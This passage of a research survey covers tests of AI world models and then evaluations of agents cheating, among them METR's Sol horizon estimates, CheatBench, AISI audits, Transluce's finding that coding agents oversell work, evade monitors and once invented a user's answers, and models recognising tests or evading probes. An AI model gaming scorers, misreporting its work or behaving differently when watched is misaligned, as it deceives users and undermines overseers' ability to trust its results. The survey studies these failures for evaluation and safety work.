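The experiment also asked large language models to work out from a series of clues where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a complete set of clues. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, and its compression score was 0.21. The paper says that no model scored above 40% on compression, although its results give 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.

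Those language models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The testers also had to use written prompts, because they had no access to the models' probabilities for each step. An inconsistent answer could therefore come from either faulty reasoning about one clue or an incoherent model of the seating. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) continues this work with adversarial sequences, which testers construct to provoke errors.

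### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the paths of planets well by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those paths by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses do not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits could make the same step from paths to forces.

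The researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that predictions explain) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on small datasets for new tasks. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, its generalisations from a few examples should have depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

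In the most direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict forces in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true values. It predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict force strength across 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

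The exact formulas probably mean little, because many odd expressions can fit poor predictions about equally well. The five formulas therefore do not necessarily represent five laws inside the network. The comparison may also be flawed, because the comparison model was given the planets' masses. The network had little chance of inferring them from positions, since a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. However, missing masses cannot explain the whole failure. Three of the five formulas omit distance, although the force should fall to a quarter when the distance doubles.

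The researchers also tested new networks on Othello. They gave boards random labels of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a few of them and repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that relies on board positions should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. On this measure, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.708 without training on Othello moves and 0.703 after learning to predict them. With that training, its score for separating different boards fell from 0.843 to 0.624.

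A further experiment suggests that the network had instead learned only what its original task required, as in the earlier examples of objective mismatch. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, the result often contained mistakes but still implied the right set of legal moves. Networks that scored better on the labelling test also learned other tasks about the board better, such as identifying which colour had more discs.

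### A dispute about the cause

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit network failed to learn Newtonian mechanics but blame the way its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, such as 3,000 and 3,001, as well as how the planets moved.

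Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained network's representations of the bins to test how well the network had learned the layout of space. The R² was about 0.86, so the network had captured the rough layout but not its finer detail. A circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud of points. A network that cannot represent distances accurately will struggle to calculate a force that depends on them.

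A linear probe may miss information, as the Othello experiments showed, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store positions in a nonlinear form. They support their explanation with experiments on a simpler problem, in which small networks predicted the movement of a point back and forth along a line. The error in the learned layout was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

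where V is the number of bins and D the number of training examples. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times larger, and keeping it constant takes about 2.2 times as much data. Fewer bins therefore help, at the cost of less precise positions.

Another solution is to use the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to small errors that accumulate as a network predicts one position after another. When they added noise to the positions during training, networks that used coordinates did better than those that used bins at every amount of data they tested.

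Even then, networks that could see a long stretch of the orbit behaved like Kepler, fitting an ellipse and continuing along it. Liu and colleagues report that restricting a network to the most recent positions led it to represent Newtonian forces instead. Physics suggests why. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's position r follows

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two recent positions and the acceleration are enough to predict the next one. A network that can see only those positions cannot fit the whole ellipse from a long history, so an accurate prediction has to take account of the acceleration.

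The dispute is therefore about why the original network failed and whether other networks must fail in the same way. Its near-perfect predictions could not settle either question, because the Keplerian and Newtonian methods both predict orbits well. The solution also relied on knowing in advance that Newton's law needs only recent positions. Someone studying an unknown process would have to guess how much history to hide from the network.

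### Simulators outside the agent

The same mismatch between scores and predictions appears when the world model is a separate simulator. Neither of the following studies tests what an agent's own network has learned about the world.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an agent that uses websites. One language model proposes clicks, a second, the simulator, predicts in words how each click would change the page, and a third scores the predicted results. The agent then makes the click with the highest score. The researchers tested the simulator by checking whether its predictions helped the scorer rank the correct action at least as high as the wrong ones. They counted a task as correct only if the scorer did so at every step tested.

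Gu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship) between simulators' scores on this test and the agent's success on live websites. They do not say how many simulators they compared, but their tables give both results for four simulators. The following table converts those results into numbers of tasks.

| Simulator | Simulator test (44 tasks) | Live websites (104 tasks) |
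|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 | 26 |
| Dreamer-7B | 23 | 25 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22 | 20 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21 | 19 |

For these four simulators, the correlation is even higher, at 0.94, but the best and worst differ by only two tasks on the first test, so a change in one or two results could alter the correlation considerably. If the test counts individual steps instead of whole tasks, the correlation for the same four falls to 0.60. Ties also count as correct, so a simulator whose predictions gave every action the same score would get full marks. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that a prediction test can replace trials on real websites.

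Adding a simulator did not always help in the live tests. An agent that chose its clicks without one completed 21 of the 104 tasks, slightly more than the agent did with either Qwen simulator.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined video simulators of the kind that the Gemini Robotics Team used to test robot policies. They compared success rates, as earlier studies had done, but also checked whether policies failed for the same reasons and at the same stage. In their main experiment, they compared seven video simulators with a conventional physics simulator, using five policies on each of 20 tasks.

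The best simulator's success rates correlated at 0.60 with those in the physics simulator, but the correlation for the stage at which policies failed was only 0.05. Chance variation between trials cannot explain the gap, because two sets of trials in the physics simulator correlated at 0.94 for success and 0.90 for the stage of failure. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed 66% of the time while grasping the smallest block and 16% while placing it. In one video simulator, these figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on that simulator would have tried to improve the robot's placing when the main problem was its grasping.

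The simulators also missed changes that made a policy fail. Turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points. Across 60 pairs of similar scenes, 95% of the predicted changes were too small.

The last figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the scenes. They selected pairs in which the success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points, so a simulator had more room to underestimate the change than to exaggerate it. The experiment therefore does not show how often simulators predict a large change where there is none. Even so, the simulators often got the direction wrong. The best simulator for each type of change predicted the direction correctly about 69% of the time when an object moved, 59% when it turned and 76%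 when its size changed.

### What probes, interventions and behavioural tests establish

A probe can show that a network contains information about the world, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe may read several different descriptions of the world from the same network activity without showing which one affects the output. For example, a probe of the taxi network trained on shortest routes identified the taxi's location 91% of the time, yet a single detour was usually enough to make the network's directions fail.

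A probe's failure is also inconclusive, as the linear Othello probes showed. More powerful probes can find information in more forms, but they may also calculate the answer from traces of the input. Testing the same probe on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did, helps to tell which is happening.

Interventions give better evidence that a network uses the information it represents. If changing a represented disc changes the predicted moves in the right way, the altered activity affects those predictions. However, the intervention may also change other information, and success with one disc does not show that the network represents the whole board consistently. A failed intervention may mean only that the network has another copy of the information. Researchers can also intervene on a whole component. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulator from their web agent and had the scorer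 judge the proposed clicks directly, most of the improvement over the simpler agent disappeared. The simulator's predictions, accurate or not, evidently affected the agent's choices.

Compression, distinction and detour tests need no access to the network's internals and can show whether its behaviour fits a single consistent world. They cannot locate a fault, and they cover only the task tested. Othello-GPT passed the compression and distinction tests for legal moves after training on random games, but the fine-tuned Othello networks made little use of the board when they learned something new. The comparison is inexact because these were different networks, but a network could use an accurate representation for one task and not for another.

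Fine-tuning tests what a network readily learns from a few new examples. This is closer to how people adapt AI systems to new work, but it changes the network under test. A poor result may mean the network lacked the information, or that the small amount of extra training did not connect it to the new task.

All these methods need someone to supply the true state of the world, or at least a description of that state to look for. Researchers can do this for a board game or a street map, but Vafa and colleagues leave open how to extend their tests to worlds with more complicated or unknown rules, which include most places where people would want an AI agent to work.

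## What tests and use of current AI systems show

Current AI agents write software, use websites and prepare business documents. Nobody can track the full state of this work the way researchers can track the board in a game of Othello, so evaluators mostly score results. In 2025 and 2026, several evaluators also examined how agents reached their results, and found that a score can be impossible to interpret without that information.

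### One set of runs, three scores

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that measures AI capabilities, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces Sol as the company's new flagship model. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the horizon is not how long an agent can keep running.

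METR estimates an agent's horizon by giving it software tasks of many lengths, fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to task length, and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software, and its estimated horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

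| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

To see how the same runs can give such different answers, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths.

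| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating attempts | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50% at a task length of about 9 hours. If it counts as success, the rate never falls below 80%, so the horizon is longer than the longest task and can't be estimated from the data. Discarding the cheating attempts puts the horizon at 64 hours, but that figure depends on two runs. METR had the same difficulty with Sol, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

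If evaluators count cheating as failure, the score estimates how many tasks the agent will complete within the rules. This may understate what the agent can do, since an agent that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. If they count cheating as success, the score estimates how often the scoring software will accept the agent's work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating would give a fair estimate of how well agents can solve tasks without cheating if they cheated at random. But they probably cheat more on the tasks they find hardest, which leaves too many easy tasks in the sample.

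Even the lowest figure assumes that METR caught all the cheating, because any cheating it missed would count as a success. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

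### Perfect scores without solving a task

The scoring software partly determines how far a score can depart from ability. At the University of California, Berkeley, Hao Wang and his colleagues built an agent to exploit weaknesses in eight prominent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent solved none of the tasks but scored 100% on five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer. The team blamed a general failure to isolate agents from the software that scores them.

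The Berkeley result proves that an agent can get a near-perfect score on these benchmarks with no relevant ability. Because the team built its agent to do this, the result does not show that any published score was obtained the same way. To find out how often ordinary agents cheat, evaluators have to read transcripts, the records of what agents did and wrote during a test.

The rates of cheating found in such audits vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, in which 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) involved cheating. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, looked for Cybench exercises that agents had solved with answers from the internet, and found three for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for its o3 and none for the other models it checked. But Buntz reports that METR found in 2025 that older models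 had gamed the score in every run of certain research tasks where agents could see the scoring function. Gaming at that rate leaves no valid results to score. A rate of 3.4% would barely alter an agent's score, though it could change the order of two close competitors.

Results alone can sometimes expose a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that works on the public data but not on held-out data, and treats a gap between the two scores as evidence of cheating. An agent that scores 95% on the public data and 70% on the held-out data has probably used the shortcut. The comparison works when the evaluator has a second dataset without the shortcut, but it would not detect an agent that had tampered with the scoring of both datasets.

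### How often agents take a planted shortcut

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a benchmark to measure cheating directly. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten categories of task, including mathematical research, protein design and board games. In most categories, the agent gets a hard task that looks possible, a context that implies it should do its own work, and a planted clue to a shortcut. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to use what the clue leads to, even if the attempt fails, but not if it only finds the clue. One category instead measures sycophancy, by how far an agent shifts its probability estimates towards the user's views or interests.

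The overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, but they varied widely between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games but in every knowledge-work task, such as preparing documents for a client. Even Opus 5.5, with the lowest overall rate, cheated in 62% of the mathematical tasks. An evaluator who had tested Fable 5.1 only on board games would have badly underestimated how often it cheats when preparing documents.

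Cheating rates also depend on the instructions and on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's harness to a general one, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Changing one sentence of the instructions for a chess task greatly reduced cheating. Telling agents not to cheat, or to do their own work, often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after being reminded to do its own work. A company that changes a model's harness or instructions therefore needs to test it again.

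A more capable agent may cheat more because it notices more opportunities. If an agent finds 40% of the clues and acts on half of those, it cheats in 20% of tasks. If it gets better at searching and finds 80%, but still acts on half, it cheats in 40% of tasks without being any more willing to cheat. Phan and colleagues found that the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer clues than newer models and also acted on a smaller share of those they discovered, so better searching does not explain all of the newer models' additional cheating.

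The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no such pattern in its own tests on hacking tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, but the stronger models were no more likely to cheat than the weaker ones, and AISI thinks training matters more than capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's rates are not comparable with CheatBench's because AISI's tasks had explicit rules, while CheatBench mostly relies on implied ones.

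The security company Gray Swan also tested three of the same models. The table compares Gray Swan's figures, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, with those from CheatBench.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the other two models in both tests, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference. The tests differ on which of the other two cheats more, and neither set of percentages would reliably predict the rates on a third set of tasks. An agent's rank also depends on which other agents are tested. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 48.2%, in an earlier set of CheatBench results covered by Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). Its rate is almost the same in the nine-agent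 comparison, but three agents there have lower rates.

CheatBench has other weaknesses. Its judgements depend on what a reasonable worker would think the context implies, and people may disagree about that. Its average gives the sycophancy figure, which is not a cheating rate, the same weight as the cheating rates from other categories. Some categories contain only about 20 examples, so an agent that never cheats in one of them could still have a true cheating rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence, even on the same kinds of task. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

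### Cheating in ordinary coding work

Tests that plant opportunities to mislead people don't show how often agents do so in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used coding agents. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. The study looked for overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is, and monitor evasion, where it weakens a check on its work without permission. It classed a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

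| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Transluce's summary gives a rate of around 2% for each behaviour, but that applies only to SWE-chat. The rate across both sources is about 1.1%. The difference between the sources matters more than either average, because a company whose engineers resemble Transluce's might see almost no severe cases, while another might see one or two in every hundred sessions for each behaviour. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because people chose different models for different work.

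A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the sessions. When a behaviour is rare, even an accurate judge can raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 sessions in 1,000 contain a severe case, and a judge catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. More than a third of the roughly 28 sessions it flags will be mistakes. To deal with this, the team asked a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to argue against each severe verdict while they were refining the judge's instructions, and they reviewed the disagreements by hand, according to the longer version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. This procedure was better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cases, so the published rates may be too low.

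### When an agent recognises a test

Another advantage of real sessions over tests is that the agent has no test to recognise. The May 2025 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, describes a study in which researchers collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. On transcripts of agents using tools, it scored 0.95.

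That model is now old, and answering a direct question is easier than raising the question unprompted. But METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment during tests in 2026, and describes the model's awareness of its situation as substantial.

The effect on test results can be large. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of the cases it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real uses for tests, it will misbehave in 0.2% of tests and 1.8% of real uses. If it recognises 60% of tests and mistakes 40% of real uses for tests, the rates will be 0.8% and 1.2%. A test that is hard to distinguish from real use therefore gives a much better forecast of how often the agent will misbehave in real use.

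The evidence so far does not show that current agents behave this way. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty did not cheat less than the rest. However, agents may suspect a test without saying so. The most blatant opportunities to cheat may also arouse the most suspicion and attract the most cheating, which could hide a restraining effect of suspicion. Recognising a test could even increase cheating, if an agent takes a task's rules less seriously when it sees the task as an artificial exercise.

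Even when a model does not recognise that it is being tested, the results may not predict how it behaves in a different kind of task. The November 2025 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* covers experiments with models that had become misaligned as they learned to game their rewards. Standard safety training made them behave well in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but they kept up to 70% of their earlier misalignment when they worked as agents.

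### An accurate model of the scorer

Checking an agent's world model often would not reveal cheating that its score conceals, because an agent that deliberately games a scorer needs to predict that scorer well. For example, two coding agents could face the same task with the same accurate model of their options, even if only one of them cheats.

| Action | Chance of solving the user's problem | Chance of a passing score |
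|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 30% | 30% |
| Shortcut | 0% | 95% |

One agent optimises for solving the problem and makes an honest attempt, while the other optimises for a passing score and takes the shortcut. An evaluator who compares all four predictions with the true frequencies will find no error in either agent. The scores are misleading, because the agent that never solves anything passes 95% of the time and the honest one passes 30%.

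A more accurate world model can make an agent behave worse. If the second agent wrongly believed that the shortcut would pass only 20% of the time, it would make an honest attempt. If that belief were corrected, it would cheat. The same applies to an agent's beliefs about tests, since correctly recognising a test is a sign of an accurate world model. Accurate beliefs are evidence of what an agent can foresee, but not of what it is trying to bring about.

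Evaluators learn more from checking an agent's world model when they also look at what the agent chooses. If an agent predicts that a shortcut has no chance of solving the user's problem and takes it anyway, it probably isn't trying to solve the problem, provided that it acts on the prediction it reported. In one CheatBench run, after submitting seven unsuccessful protein designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs because using them would misrepresent its ability. In its next step, it opened them. It correctly understood what the task required, so teaching it the rule again probably would not have helped.

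Cheating does not prove that an agent has an accurate model either. If training has rewarded a shortcut often enough, an agent may repeat it out of something like habit, without predicting what the scorer will do. Help Net Security reports that AISI does not think the models it tested were trying to deceive anyone. To test whether an agent models its scorer, an evaluator could change how the scorer works, tell the agent, and see whether the cheating stops.

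### What transcripts leave out

A transcript contains an agent's actions, its tools' responses and any reasoning it writes down, but it may not contain the advance predictions needed to test the agent's world model. The cheating rates above are based on what agents did and wrote, so they provide little evidence of how well those agents predict the consequences of their actions.

In one of Transluce's cases, a user asked an agent to interview them about a software project and record their decisions. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a particular choice, and it saved these choices as the user's decisions. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent said it had made them up.

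The transcript proves that the record was false and that the agent had no basis for it, but it doesn't show why the agent wrote it. The agent may have mistaken an empty reply for an answer, in which case it had a wrong model of its tool, and better training on empty replies might fix that. Or it may have expected the user to agree with the recorded choices, in which case it would have invented the answers even with a perfect model of the tool. An evaluator could learn more by restarting a copy of the agent just after an empty reply and asking it how likely the user would be to confirm the recorded choice. Its answer would be good evidence but not proof, because the question might change what the agent notices.

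Models' stated reasoning is also incomplete. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models identified their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. According to Help Net Security, models that did consider whether an action would be cheating still took it. AISI currently combines an automated monitor with human review, but has not established that this will keep working as models improve.

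### Fewer faults or better hiding

These gaps make it hard to interpret a fall in the observed rate of misbehaviour. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 4% of sessions and its monitor detects half the cases, so the observed rate is 2%. If a new version misbehaves in 3% of sessions but the monitor detects only a fifth of them, the observed rate drops to 0.6%, and most of that drop comes from worse detection.

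OpenAI found and reported incidents of cheating and concealment by Sol, many of them fairly obvious, which suggests to METR that the company would also have caught more dangerous tendencies. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, since such training can teach a model to hide its intentions. But METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A commentary on the next flagship's system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, raises a similar concern about a model that misbehaves less often and hides it better.

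The reassuring conclusion is the weaker of the two, because a monitor's success in catching obvious misconduct does not show how often it would catch misconduct that an agent tries to hide. METR acknowledges that outsiders cannot settle the question with ordinary tests before release, because settling it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### What an audit of internals could add

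An auditor with such access could look for internal activity that indicates whether a model classifies its situation as a test, suppress it, and repeat the test. If cheating rose from 2% to 10%, the low original rate would have depended on that classification, and the auditor could not have learned this from the score or the transcript. If the rate stayed at 2%, the auditor would have some evidence that it did not depend on the classification, though the intervention might have missed another copy of the same information in the network.

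The December 2025 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that researchers can fine-tune models to evade probes on demand, including probes that were not used in training. The experiment shows that a model can acquire this ability, but not that any released model has it. Even so, an auditor should not treat a probe's failure to detect a belief as proof that the belief is absent, particularly if the developer used similar probes while training the model.

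Finding out what a model believes about its situation also wouldn't reveal its goals. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, calls the lack of good ways to measure models' goals and values "a pretty glaring omission" in current testing. He thinks models' behaviour clearly shows that they are pursuing some objective, but that it is still difficult to read that objective from their internals.

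## Proposals that test a model and then judge results inside it

Agents can game a score, and an accurate world model does not show what an agent is trying to achieve. In several proposals, developers therefore first test a model of the world against observations, then judge an agent by the results the model predicts for it. If this works, people can reject a harmful plan before an agent carries it out, and the agent gains less by interfering with the instruments that measure its success.

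### Utility computed from a learned model

An agent that maximises a signal from its sensors may do best by changing the signal. Ring and Orseau illustrated this in 2011 with the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. Suppose the agent can earn up to 1 per step, averages r without the box and would get 1 every time with it. If the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, using it is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better when P is above 1/(2 − r). For an agent that averages 0.8, this threshold is about 83%, and the agent can explore until it is almost certain that the box exists.

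Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first finds the model that best explains its history of actions and observations, with a preference for short models. It then calculates utility from the states of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history, q is the learned model, and z is one possible sequence of hidden states. The sum runs over all such sequences.

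One of Hibbard's examples amounts to a switch that is set at random every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent must predict the switch's next position and can overwrite its own view of the switch. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. The table shows what it gains or loses by overwriting its view.

| Utility depends on | Agent watches the switch | Agent overwrites its view |
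|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch in the learned model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent whose utility depends on its observations can overwrite its view to match its prediction every time. But if its utility depends on the switch itself, overwriting the view means it has to guess the switch's state.

The protection comes from the agent's need for information, so it disappears when the agent no longer needs any. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observations. He also supports the protection with two examples, not a general proof. He does prove that an agent will not rewrite its utility function to benefit from the delusion box if it changes itself only for a strict improvement by its current standard and nothing else can alter its program.

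### Finding the right thing in the model

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function can only describe what to look for in that model. In the switch example, the description is "the environment variable that is observed", and only one variable fits. If the goal is to keep John Smith healthy, the agent has to find the parts of its model that represent John Smith and his health. The search may find nothing, or several candidates. For chess, the designer can avoid the problem by supplying the whole model in advance. Hibbard accepts that the method cannot work if the designer knows nothing about the environment.

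A description that matches something close to its intended target may be worse than one that matches nothing. If the description of John Smith's health picks out his medical records instead, the agent can raise its utility by falsifying them. The original problem would then return, even though the agent's model would be accurate and its view of the records uncorrupted.

A 2022 essay, *Finding Goals in the World Model*, proposes looking for a person's values instead of a described object. Developers would train a world model only to predict observations, locate a chosen person in it and infer what that person wants. The method favours simple goals that the person pursues much better than a random policy would. The essay acknowledges that a search for goal-directed systems might also find chess programs and thermometers. More fundamentally, nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify the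 separate computations inside a neural network's world model, so there is no agreed way to begin the search.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a certificate that outsiders can check. It has three components. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. This structure is familiar from formal verification in software engineering, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes as starting from formal descriptions of a system, its environment and the property the system should have.

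Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot support strong guarantees. They note that users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret ranks low as a world model, and one that experts have fully audited ranks much higher. They count a verification method as strong only if it provides a proof, a reliable limit on the chance of failure, or a known measure of how much remains unchecked.

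Suppose a maintenance robot takes 1,000 actions per shift, and the specification allows at most a 1% chance of a burst pipe per shift. The verifier proves that, in a model of the plant, the robot's policy keeps this chance to at most 0.1%. The verifier is still judging the robot by predicted outcomes. The plant's owner wants a limit on the chance of a burst in the real plant, and that limit also depends on the model's accuracy.

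Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that always meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For the robot, the chance that the model goes wrong at some point adds to the 0.1% chance of a burst within the model. If ε is one in 10,000, the model may go wrong in 9.5% of shifts, so the guarantee for the real plant is only that the chance of a burst is at most 9.6%. To meet the 1% limit, ε has to be about nine in a million. The simulation lemma describes the same growth of small errors over long plans.

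An evaluator has to establish that figure by observation. If the model lists the possible results of each action, a wrong prediction is easy to recognise, because the actual result is not on the list. By the rule of three, the evaluator would need about 330,000 correct predictions in a row to show that ε is at most nine in a million. Testing the robot directly would take about as much work, since 300 shifts (300,000 actions) without a burst would support the same 1% limit.

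The advantage of testing the model is that the evidence can be reused. A new robot needs another 300 clean shifts to be judged by its results, but the same tested model can be used in a new proof. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this kind of reuse to make safety checks require fewer resources over time. However, the second robot may do things the first never tried, and observing the first robot would not have tested the model's predictions about those actions.

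### Catching a harmful policy in the model

Writing as davidad (2022), Dalrymple had earlier given a reason to judge policies this way. He argues in *Reframing inner alignment* that if a deceptive policy is bad, it "must concretely do bad stuff on some trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible course of events. Scoring a policy across every trajectory can therefore reveal the harm even if no one detects the deception.

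For example, suppose an office agent behaves well in tests but steals data when it sees signs of real use. A tester could run it 3,000 times and see nothing wrong. A verifier would check every situation that the model allows, including those with signs of real use, and would find the theft. It would also find the problem if the agent leaked the data through incompetence rather than on purpose, which is part of the argument's appeal. Davidad expects tools that look for deception inside a network to be fragile, because training could produce the same behaviour in a form that the tools don't detect.

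Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model might differ from reality in ways an agent could notice. If real files carry a timestamp that the modelled files lack, an agent that steals only when it sees the timestamp is harmless on every modelled trajectory. davidad accepted this weakness but argued that its size depends on how far the model is from reality. He suggested that a total variation distance of 1% could cause only about a 1% chance of failure this way, though he was not sure of the exact theorem.

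The suggestion is right if the distance is measured over whole trajectories under the policy in question, rather than single steps, because errors accumulate. The timestamp is a harder case. If every real file has one and no modelled file does, the distance is 100%, even if the model predicts everything else perfectly. Testing the model only on events that matter for safety, such as thefts, would miss this difference. The model also has to match reality in anything an agent could use to tell the two apart.

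Another commenter, TurnTrout, thought it extremely likely that some policies could do harm and still score well by exploiting flaws in the scoring function. davidad replied that any such flaw would be a failure to define harm properly, which his plan already has to avoid. He is right about the source of the problem, but identifying it doesn't reduce the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law also applies to measurable stand-ins for harm.

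### Incomplete models, complexity and cost

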